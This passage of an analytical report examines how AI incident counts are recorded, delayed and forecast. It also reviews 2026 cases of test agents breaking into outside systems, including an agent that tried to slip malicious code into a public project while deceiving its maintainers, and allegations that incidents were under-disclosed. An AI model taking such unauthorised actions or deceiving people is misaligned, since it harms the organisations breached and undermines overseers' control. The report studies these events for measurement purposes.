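Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harmful event must pass to be counted in a database. The event must be detectable, and someone must recognise that AI was involved. Someone must create a record that survives, and that record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

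The pass rates of the six filters multiply, so a small change in each can produce a large change in the count. If each filter lets through 60% of events, the database records 4.7% of them. If each then lets through 66%, the database records 8.3%, and the count rises by 77% although the number of harmful events has stayed the same.

Growing attention to AI probably inflates the trend, because journalists who look for AI failures find more of them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, that attention tends to rise with use. Recorded incidents can then grow with use even if the number of failures doesn't. The OECD says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have become a smaller share of all AI news. This suggests much of the increase reflects general interest in AI, although news about investment or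 new products can grow for reasons unrelated to safety.

AIID can also increase the media attention that leads to new submissions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that AIID described deepfake fraud as "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, The Guardian described this fraud as a problem of industrial scale. Such coverage may lead other journalists to report similar cases, which contributors then submit to AIID.

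The counts also depend on the habits of a few people. By early 2026, one person had compiled about half of AIID's reports. If such a contributor stops or starts searching in another language, the count changes even if incidents are happening at the same rate.

Other changes hide growth. Journalists may lose interest in a type of failure as it becomes common, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing underreporting outweighs the effect of attention. AIID's totals are weak evidence of such a decline in coverage. In October 2025 the database had about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, or 4.4 per incident. By mid-May 2026 it had 6,173 reports (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), which is only about three new reports for each of the roughly 280 incidents added since October. However, recent incidents have had less time to attract coverage, and events found years later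 in local news may never have had much.

The database can also run short of staff. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) began a series of posts about the database's need for money. If editors can process only a certain number of incidents a month, the monthly count will stop growing when it reaches that limit, much as confirmed COVID-19 cases did when laboratories ran out of tests.

Companies know about many failures that journalists never hear of, but they have a legal reason not to write them down. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's detailed account of harm can become evidence against it in court. More lawsuits may therefore make companies more secretive. But lawsuits also create public records, and many of the OECD entries on self-harm were about lawsuits, so their overall effect on the incident count is uncertain.

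Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test a news-based count against a much more complete one. Companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports month by month with AIID's incidents and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not raise it much. After a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise suspended its operations and its collisions fell almost to zero, but AIID's count rose because the media covered the story heavily.

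The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIID, which also covers other states and Tesla's driver-assistance system. AIID had at most four such incidents in any month, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. The match could be better over several years, which matters more for a doubling time. But the poor monthly match does mean that a sudden rise in AIID is weak evidence of a sudden rise in harm.

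### Dividing incidents by use

If use grows faster than incidents, incidents per use should be falling. Trout and colleagues tried to measure this with two indices, each set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages AIID's count of generative and frontier AI incidents, lawsuits, and moderation figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as banned accounts. The usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages, tokens, and companies' spending on AI models, and counts spending twice to balance the consumer figures.

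| | 2025 level (2023 = 1) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3.8 | about 12 months |
| Use | 19.3 | about 6 months |
| Incidents per use | 0.20 | halves about every 10 months |

Incidents per use thus appear to have fallen by 80% in two years. The ratio still fell to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level when Trout and colleagues left out any single data series. When they left out two at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures, which are mostly missing for 2023.

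These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one source, but they can't correct a bias that many of the sources share. AIID and the courts can both handle only a limited number of cases, so any ratio based on them will tend to fall when use grows 19-fold. The usage figures may also grow faster than the opportunities for harm. Newer models use many more tokens to reason about the same question, and spending on models rose 25-fold. Most of the usage data also describe consumers, which makes them less useful to an insurer interested in business agents.

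The companies' moderation figures also have problems, because they include harm that the companies prevented and rise when the companies get better at detecting abuse. In 2024 OpenAI removed a large number of shared links to ChatGPT conversations at once. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals because they would have made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Including them would have made growth from 2024 to 2025 look much lower.

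The fall was far smaller when both figures came from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold and daily messages 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%, compared with the fall of about 56% a year implied by the combined indices. Better detection may hide part of OpenAI's improvement, but the comparison is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure. Trout and colleagues call their result "directional but not definitive". Use has clearly grown faster than recorded incidents, but we can't tell from these data how much safer each use has become.

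Mengesha and colleagues avoided the databases' gaps by estimating harm from usage data and model tests. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all American chatbot users and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then estimated how many were harmful, using OpenAI's tests of how often its models respond badly to difficult conversations of this kind. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while the total tripled.

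On these numbers, harm per conversation fell by about 44%. But Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so exposure largely cancels when they divide by it. The whole improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's tests, from which they estimated that bad responses fell from about 60% to 8% by the end of 2025. If other companies' chatbots improved less, or real conversations are unlike the tests, the estimate is too optimistic. In simulations that allowed for errors in the inputs, use rose while harm per use fell in 59% of cases. Both rose in 10%, and the rest were too close to classify.

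Miles driven are a more natural measure of exposure for self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 AIID incidents against 23.4 million miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The raw count stayed flat while incidents per mile declined, but the decline could easily be due to chance, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

### Estimating incidents not yet recorded

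The latest months in a database always look too quiet, because some incidents have not reached it yet. A nowcast corrects for this using past delays. If F(d) is the share of incidents that editors have usually recorded d months after they happened, then

estimated total = recorded so far / F(d).

If 60% of incidents are on record after three months, and the database contains 90 incidents of that age, the estimated total is 90 / 0.6 = 150, so 60 incidents are probably still missing. The same calculation for older quarters, again with invented figures, shows how reporting delay can hide a trend.

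| Age of the incidents | Recorded so far | Share usually recorded | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| 9 months | 99 | 90% | 110 |
| 6 months | 104 | 80% | 130 |
| 3 months | 90 | 60% | 150 |

Judging by the recorded counts, incidents grew slowly and are now declining. The corrected counts, however, rise by half over nine months, a doubling time of about 15 months.

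Even if the delays are exactly as expected, chance alone gives the estimate of 150 a range of about 130 to 170. The estimate becomes 180 if the true share is 50% instead of 60%, and 129 if it is 70%. The newest quarter's count is therefore the least certain, though it has the most influence on whether growth seems to be speeding up.

Abraham and colleagues used this method on AIID, and their data show that one delay curve won't fit every kind of incident. The average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. They adjusted the last six months of the self-driving car series and the last four months of the deepfake series.

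The method also assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose editors start recording 75% of incidents within three months. They will have about 113 of the 150 on file, and dividing by the old 60% gives 188. The nowcast would then show a rise in incidents when only the editing had sped up. Abraham and colleagues list changing delays as a problem for future work. The delay they use also seems to run from the event to the news report, so it may leave out the wait between the report and its entry in AIID. That wait can be long, as the Balkan advertisements from 2024 show.

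### Adjusting for attention

To separate attention from harm, Abraham and colleagues added Google searches for "deepfake" to a statistical model of deepfake incidents. In simplified form, the model is

ln(expected incidents) = ln(exposure) + a + b · attention.

Exposure has a fixed weight, so doubling use should double the number of incidents. The coefficient b measures how strongly incidents rise with searches, the measure of attention. Any change in incidents that exposure and attention don't explain is an estimate of the change in risk.

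A one-unit rise in the search measure was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so attention could have had a large effect or none. Exposure was even harder to measure, since nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues used the number of programmers who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on the website GitHub, and gave older bookmarks less weight. This may show how popular the software is with programmers, but it is a poor measure of how many people use it for fraud.

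Even with perfect data, this correction can hide real growth in harm, because people search for deepfakes partly in response to the harm deepfakes cause. If harm doubles and searches double as a result, researchers using the model may attribute the extra incidents to attention and conclude that risk has not changed. The correction works only if attention changes for reasons unrelated to harm, such as the release of a film about deepfakes. Researchers could learn more by checking whether well-documented harms, such as deaths or court judgments, grow at the same rate as minor harms, whose reporting depends more on publicity.

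### A forecast of six to eleven times as many incidents

In January 2026, a team that had begun its work at a hackathon used AIID to forecast incidents up to 2030. Its model is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, with a bend in 2021:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b · year + c · (years since 2021, or 0 before).

After 2021 the expected count grows by the same percentage every year, so the forecast extrapolates with a constant doubling time. The team gave recent years more weight, scaled up the incomplete count for 2025, and ran many simulations to get 90% prediction intervals.

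It projected 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. Over five years, that is growth of 43 to 62% a year, or a doubling time of 17 to 23 months. From the AI Index's 362 incidents for 2025, it would mean about 2,200 to 4,000 in 2030.

Steady growth at those rates would give between 520 and 585 incidents for 2026. AIID added 257 from February to July, an annual pace of 514, just below that range. The comparison is rough because these additions include older events, and AIID will keep adding incidents from 2026 for years. The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far, but half a year of data is a weak test of a five-year projection.

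The range for 2030 is probably too narrow. In the backtest, the team predicted 2022 to 2024 from earlier data and used the errors to set the width of its intervals. The model did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not beat that average every time. Three years are too few to show how often the growth rate changes. Poisson regression also assumes that incidents happen independently, in which case the variance of a count equals its average. In some of the data that Abraham and colleagues examined, the variance was more than 12 times the average, because one scandal or new tool can produce many incidents at once. If that ratio applied to a yearly total of 550, chance alone could move the total by about 160 in either direction, compared with about 45 under the Poisson assumption.

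The forecast also depends on how fast AIID's editors can add incidents. To record 2,200 to 4,000 a year, they would have to add 6 to 11 a day, compared with about one a day in 2025. Without more staff or better software, the count may level off long before 2030 even if harm keeps growing. The team acknowledged that its forecast covers only recorded incidents and doesn't account for future laws.

It forecast the fastest growth in malicious use, misinformation and failures of AI systems. The counts in these categories depend on how software labels each incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight language models with two expert reviewers at this task to improve the labelling. If MIT switches models, some categories could grow or shrink simply because incidents move between them.

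### What mandatory reporting would change

Mandatory reporting would help most with events that a company knows about and journalists don't. Deadlines would also make delays shorter and more predictable, which would improve nowcasts. If companies also had to report use, as California requires for self-driving cars' mileage, analysts could calculate incident rates without relying on bookmarks or spending to estimate use. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes McGregor on another reason to require reports: without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for the harm done by the least responsible one.

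The laws passed so far will add little to public counts of AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported but does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers and extreme cases, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model, and neither requires public disclosure. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of incident and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because governments already have systems for collecting those reports and companies object less.

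If governments introduced broad mandatory reporting and published the results, the count would probably jump. In California, companies reported up to 22 collisions by self-driving cars in a month, while AIID never recorded more than four incidents. A database that switched from news to company reports could therefore grow several-fold even if the number of collisions stayed the same. Anyone who calculated a doubling time across the switch would repeat the mistake of joining the two versions of the Census Bureau's question on AI use.

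The count might keep rising for a year or two after that, as companies learn what they have to report. Some may report trivial problems to be safe, and others may interpret "serious" as narrowly as they can. The number of incidents that AI companies disclose voluntarily, such as agents breaking into outside systems during tests, can also change with how hard the companies look for them.

To keep the old trend usable, AIID and the OECD would need to continue collecting incidents from the news for at least a year after mandatory reporting begins, and to publish those counts separately from the company reports. Forecasters could then compare how much each series rises over the same months. They would still need several years of company reports to calculate a reliable doubling time from that series.

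## AI agents that reached outside systems without permission in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over the next ten weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google reported similar cases, and OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Several of these incidents had happened before the attack on Hugging Face and only came to light because of it, so the announcements could make such incidents seem to be increasing faster than they were.

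### When the events happened and when they became public

The table lists eleven cases in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, on outside systems without permission. Most happened while a developer or an independent tester was training or testing the agents.

| Case | Happened | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | from April | 30 July |
| Google's case | May | about 19 September |
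| OpenAI's agents, a German wiki | by June | early September |
| OpenAI's agent, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | September |
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, tests by the UK's AISI | 25 to 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI's models, tests by the company Irregular | July | 4 August |
| Meta's model, one organisation | not stated | 5 August |
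| OpenAI's agents, images from ChatGPT users | not stated | 25 September |
| Attempt on a Canadian government site | not stated | 30 September |
| Several developers' agents, Indian organisations | not stated | 15 October |

The cases vary greatly in severity. In Australia, an agent opened non-public files, but no patient records were found, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The Canadian attempt failed, according to SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*. The list leaves out a December case from The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) because it isn't clear who ran the agent. Criminals also use AI agents, and counting their attacks together with developers' accidents would measure two different things.

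The Hugging Face incident could be counted in May, June or July, depending on which event is used to date it. The attack took place in July, but CyberScoop dates the earliest related activity by OpenAI's agents to 8 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test.

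Counting each case once, by its earliest date in the table, gives two very different monthly series.

| | By date of event | By date of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1 | 0 |
| May | 1 | 0 |
| June | 2 | 0 |
| July | 3 | 2 |
| August | 0 | 3 |
| September | 0 | 5 |
| October | 0 | 1 |
| Date not stated | 4 | 0 |

A line fitted to the events from April to July gives a doubling time of about 1.7 months. The disclosures from July to September give about 1.5 months, but one more case in September would have shortened this to 1.3 months, and one fewer would have lengthened it to 2. Neither figure is worth extrapolating. Growth ended in July when cases are counted by date of event, but continued until September when they are counted by date of disclosure.

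The difference is larger over half-years. Disclosures rose from none in the first half of 2026 to eleven in the second. Of the seven cases with known start dates, four began in the first half and three in the second. If the four undated cases all began in the second half, the number of cases begun per half-year rose from four to seven, a doubling time of about seven months. If they all began in the first half, the number fell from eight to three.

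The zeros after July don't show that the problem stopped, because some events from the autumn may still be unknown. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face and of AISI's case within about ten days, but learned of the cases from April to June only after two to four months. A nowcast could not reliably correct for these delays, because each delay depends on who finds the event and whether they were looking for it.

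Incident databases can add further delay. The OECD monitor's entry on the breaches by Anthropic's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic disclosed them and more than four months after the first breach.

### Why one disclosure leads to others

In the clearest case of one disclosure leading to another, OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, identified all three breaches the next day and published them on 30 July. Most of the delay of over three months therefore came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the breaches. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

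All three breaches came from tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website in such a test, and OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August. Both cases happened because a misconfiguration left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. Since the same testing company's mistakes caused both, these disclosures are not independent evidence of an industry-wide trend. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler had already cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

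OpenAI's own search is much larger. It covers about 50 petabytes of data, and the company had warned that it could take months, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). As a result of the search, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations by 26 September, but a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent had broken in. Counting every notified organisation as a victim, and starting from Hugging Face alone on 21 July, would give a doubling time of ten days.

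Journalists and outside researchers also started looking for such cases. Researchers made the German wiki case public in September. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered it similar to problems it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for what to disclose. Part of the increase in September may therefore reflect a change in what people thought worth reporting. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users but declined to say when (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

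On 3 August, 15 American states jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). California opened a formal investigation in September and sued the company in November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than it had made public. India's government cybersecurity agency announced on 15 October that AI developers had reported cases of unauthorised access there. According to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, none of the Indian organisations had detected the access.

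The lawsuit also gives a rough reporting rate. The state alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, or at most 35% (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). No court has tested this claim, and some of the 80 may not have affected outsiders. If OpenAI disclosed the other 52, the public count would nearly triple even if no new incidents occurred.

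A search through old records can make incidents appear to grow exponentially even when they happen at a constant rate. Suppose 10 incidents have happened every month since January and nobody looks for them until July. By the end of July there are 70 to find. Companies find a tenth of the outstanding cases that month, a quarter in August as more companies join the search, and half each month after that.

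| | July | August | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New incidents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents disclosed | 7 | 18 | 32 | 21 | 16 | 13 |

From July to September, disclosures double in less than a month. They then fall as the backlog shrinks, which could look like an improvement in safety. The real disclosures also peaked in September, though eleven cases are too few to show that a backlog was the reason. Some would have come to light without a search of old logs. AISI, for example, discovered its case through a security alert.

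### More runs bring more incidents

The number of incidents also depends on how much developers test their agents. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. With 1.4 million similar runs, it should expect about 60, even if the models and tests stayed the same.

The risk of an incident also grows with the length of a run. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving its permitted area in any hour, the risk over a 16-hour run is about 1.6%. As agents take on longer tasks, incidents per run can rise even if incidents per hour do not, so agent-hours are usually a better measure of exposure than runs.

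Exposure can also fall suddenly. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. AISI stopped its related tests on 28 July, and Irregular had paused its evaluations by early August. These decisions should have lowered the number of events from August onwards, but they did not make any model safer. OpenAI's training pauses probably also reduced exposure.

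The count will rise again when testing resumes. Suppose a company normally has 10 incidents a month in its tests, stops testing at the start of August and restarts in mid-September. It would record no incidents in August, 5 in September and 10 in October. Someone comparing September with October would calculate a doubling time of one month, though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

A halt can lower the risk later if the company uses the time to repair its tests. Anthropic said it would monitor the tests more closely and check its partners' work more rigorously. If this succeeds, incidents per run will fall after the restart because Anthropic will be testing its models more safely. That fall would still be little evidence of how the same models behave elsewhere. Halting evaluations also deprives developers of results they use to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

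### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the clearest figures on incidents per run. In late July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

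Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 14%. The table's breakdown follows from AISI's figures, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 actions. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard choice for proportions in small samples.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
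| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5 to 14% |

The overall rate depends on how often AISI ran each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 25 of them would probably have included unsanctioned actions. As with the mix of tasks at OpenAI, a change in the mix of models can therefore raise the overall rate even if no model behaves differently. That would be a real increase in risk only if users were switching to the same models.

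The intervals are also too narrow because they assume independent runs. Some agents built on what others had left online, so one run could make misconduct in the next more likely. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would be about 3.5 to 18%. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are even less suitable as a count of incidents.

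Multiplying 8.2% by the number of agent runs worldwide would overestimate unsanctioned actions, because AISI's test made such behaviour far more likely than it is in ordinary use. AISI told the agents to attack a simulated network, gave them open internet access without telling them how they could use it, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits. Most users do not ask agents to attack networks, and the versions they use have the filters switched on.

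Anthropic's review shows how much the conditions may matter. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. The rates are not fully comparable, because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs that got into real systems. Anthropic also included all runs in which its models could have reached the internet, though many of these may have offered no easy way to do so. Even so, the gap is too large to reasonably apply either rate to people who use agents for office work.

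AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. This is somewhat reassuring, but organisations often fail to notice when an agent has entered their systems, as the Indian cases show. The rate in ordinary use may be very low, but nobody has measured it well enough to calculate a doubling time.

Repeating AISI's exercise with each new model would show whether the rate is rising, provided the conditions stayed the same. But AISI is tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, so the next exercise should produce fewer incidents even with the same models. At OpenAI, better detection may raise the number of recorded incidents. The company agreed in November to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement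 with four firms*.

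## Ways to project a trend whose growth rate may change

Even with a perfectly recorded series, a forecaster has to decide whether its growth rate will last. We can try most of the methods on one example. In February 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. If the longest horizon doubles every 89 days, METR's January estimate for models since 2024, it will reach about 206 hours by February 2027. It will reach about 83 hours at the doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days, and about 44 hours at the doubling time since 2019, which is 196 days.

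### Random walks and prediction intervals

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a very simple method on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. They treated each cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the average change per year and n(t) a random shock with standard deviation s. The forecast is the latest value plus μ for every year ahead.

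A random-walk forecast starts from the latest data point instead of following a line fitted to all the points. If a new AI model lands far above the line, a forecaster using the line expects later models to fall back towards it, but one using a random walk treats the gain as permanent. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

This method is highly sensitive to an error in the newest value, which affects both the forecast's starting point and its growth rate. The average change depends only on the first and last values, because those in between cancel out. In March, a correction by METR (2026) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. If a correction lowers only the last value in a two-year record by 20%, an 89-day doubling time becomes 93 days, and the forecast for one year ahead drops by 28%.

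Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the errors should be. If μ comes from the last m changes and the forecast is τ steps ahead, then

average squared error = s² · (m−1)/(m−3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term in the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from errors in the estimated growth rate, which matter more the further ahead the forecast reaches and less the longer the record is. The middle factor is needed because s is also estimated. With five years of data, the last bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years ahead and 100 for twenty years ahead. With twenty years of data, the twenty-year figure falls to 40.

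Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from each past date in turn, using the five yearly changes before it. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors followed the formula well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of one good year to follow another.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. The formula may therefore be too optimistic for a technology whose future is unknown, although they report that removing various data made little difference to their basic results.

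They also found that technologies that improve faster do so more erratically. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their data. Its cost fell at a continuous rate of 84% a year, with yearly shocks of about the same size. Time horizons growing 17-fold a year have a continuous rate of about 280%, so there is little precedent for forecasting them.

The prediction interval for the 12-hour example depends on s, which we can estimate from recent models. Horizons grew by about 1.0 doublings a quarter from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, 0.5 from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and 1.5 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. These rates suggest an s of roughly half a doubling, although three gaps are a very small sample. If the record consists of eight quarterly changes, the bracketed term for four quarters ahead is 4 + 16/8 = 6. The 80% interval is then 1.7 doublings either side of the 206-hour forecast, or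 62 to 680 hours. The 95% interval is about 28 to 1,500 hours, which also contains the forecasts from the two slower doubling times.

If fast quarters tend to follow fast quarters, the interval should be wider. With a moderate correlation (θ = 0.5 in Farmer and Lafond's extended formula), the 80% interval widens from 62 to 680 hours to 46 to 930 hours. But part of the variation between quarters is measurement error, which doesn't accumulate as real shocks do, so the original interval could instead be too wide.

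### Choosing where the trend begins

A forecaster who thinks the growth rate has changed can fit a line with a bend in it:

ln y = a + b·t + c · (time since the break, or 0 before it).

The growth rate is b before the break and b + c afterwards. The break is hard to date because an analyst who tries every possible date will usually find one that improves the fit, even if the true trend never changed. Testing the bent line on data left out of the fit is a better check, as in Epoch AI's comparison of curves. Epoch cautioned that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

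Ignoring a real break in a trend can cause a large forecast error. Suppose a quantity doubles every 7 months for five years and then every 3.5 months for one year. Its average doubling time over the six years is 6 months. A forecaster who uses that average for the next year expects 2 doublings. If the faster rate continues, there will be 3.4, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.7.

Using only the last year increases the error from random shocks, by an amount we can calculate from the bracket in Farmer and Lafond's formula. For a forecast four quarters ahead, the bracket is 8 with four quarterly changes and 4.7 with 24, so the typical error is about 30% larger with the short record. With shocks of half a doubling a quarter, the typical error is 1.4 doublings instead of 1.1. The short record is therefore the better choice only if there really was a break of this size. A forecaster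 who can't tell can average the two forecasts on the logarithmic scale.

### Damped trends

Instead of looking for a break in the past, a forecaster can assume that growth will gradually slow. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed the standard version, the damped trend, in 1985. If b is the current growth per month on a logarithmic scale, the forecast for h months ahead is

y(t+h) = y(t) + b · (φ + φ² + … + φ^h).

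With φ = 0.9, the growth rate shrinks by 10% every month. With φ = 1, it stays constant, as in ordinary extrapolation. The table starts from 12 hours and a doubling time of 89 days.

| Damping per month | Horizon after one year | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 206 hours | none |
| 2% | 146 hours | about 1.3 million hours |
| 5% | 95 hours | about 1,080 hours |
| 10% | 55 hours | about 101 hours |

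Damping of 10% a month is a strong claim, since it means that no model will ever have a horizon much above 100 hours. Over one year, its forecast is close to that of the slow 196-day trend.

Damped trends have a good record in forecasting competitions. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics, the damped method had an average error of about 12.7%, compared with 13.8% for the same method without damping. But few of those series grew nearly as fast as AI revenue or time horizons, and a method that works on average can still fail badly on unusual series.

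Three series from earlier sections give mixed results. The forecasts in the next table use the growth rate measured at the time, with and without damping of 10% a month.

| Series | Undamped forecast | Damped forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, October 2025 to September 2026 | 1.95 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Anthropic's run rate, December 2025 to July 2026 | $32 billion | $21 billion | over $65 billion |
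| METR's time horizon, February 2025 to February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 12 hours |

Damping nearly corrected the forecast of user numbers, which have an obvious ceiling, but made the other two forecasts worse. For solar power from 2009 to 2023, damping of 5% a year would have changed the forecast from twice the actual capacity to half of it.

### Why a ceiling is hard to find in advance

A sigmoid also slows down, but towards a ceiling that the analyst tries to estimate from the data. With K for the ceiling, T for the early doubling time and t0 for the date halfway to the ceiling, the curve is

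y = K / (1 + 2^(−(t−t0)/T)).

Long before t0, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost exactly K · 2^((t−t0)/T). This expression stays the same if K doubles and t0 moves later by one doubling time. Ceilings of 100 hours and 100,000 hours can therefore produce nearly the same early data, and no statistical method can distinguish them if those data are noisy.

Early data barely show where a trend's ceiling lies. For a horizon of 12 hours and an early doubling time of 89 days, a ceiling of 100 hours would so far have lengthened the doubling time to only 101 days, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours to 90 days. Yet the forecasts for a year later are 70 and 172 hours. This is one reason Ge and colleagues' sigmoid for METR's data went wrong within months. A ceiling is worth including when it comes from outside the series, such as the number of people online.

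METR's latest estimate of the growth rate gives a result in the middle of these forecasts. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, it would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 121 hours a year later. That is more than twice the 55 hours from the strongly damped trend and, on a logarithmic scale, closer to the 83 hours from the 131-day trend than to the 206 hours from the 89-day trend. But this calculation applies a growth rate from a different set of tasks to an old starting point. Direct measurements are even less help in choosing between the forecasts. For the end of June, the three undamped rates and the damped one give between 20 and 37 hours, while METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

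Forecasts of the time horizon's level can also miss because of errors in the human task times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times shifts every horizon by a factor of up to 2.3, and that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling times were much more stable, but lengthening an 89-day doubling time by just 10% lowers a one-year forecast from 206 hours to 159. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

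### Forecasting from compute and other inputs

Forecasters can also start from the causes of a trend. If the time horizon H depends on computing power C through H = a · C^k, then

doubling time of H = (doubling time of C) / k.

*METR Time Horizons* cites research finding that computing power and time horizons both historically grew 3- to 4-fold a year, so k was close to 1. If compute grew 3.5-fold a year, time horizons would then double about every 6.6 months. From 2024, horizons grew about tenfold a year, although spending on compute did not grow any faster. The relationship between compute and time horizons had changed, much as Lucas warned that relationships between economic variables can change when policy does.

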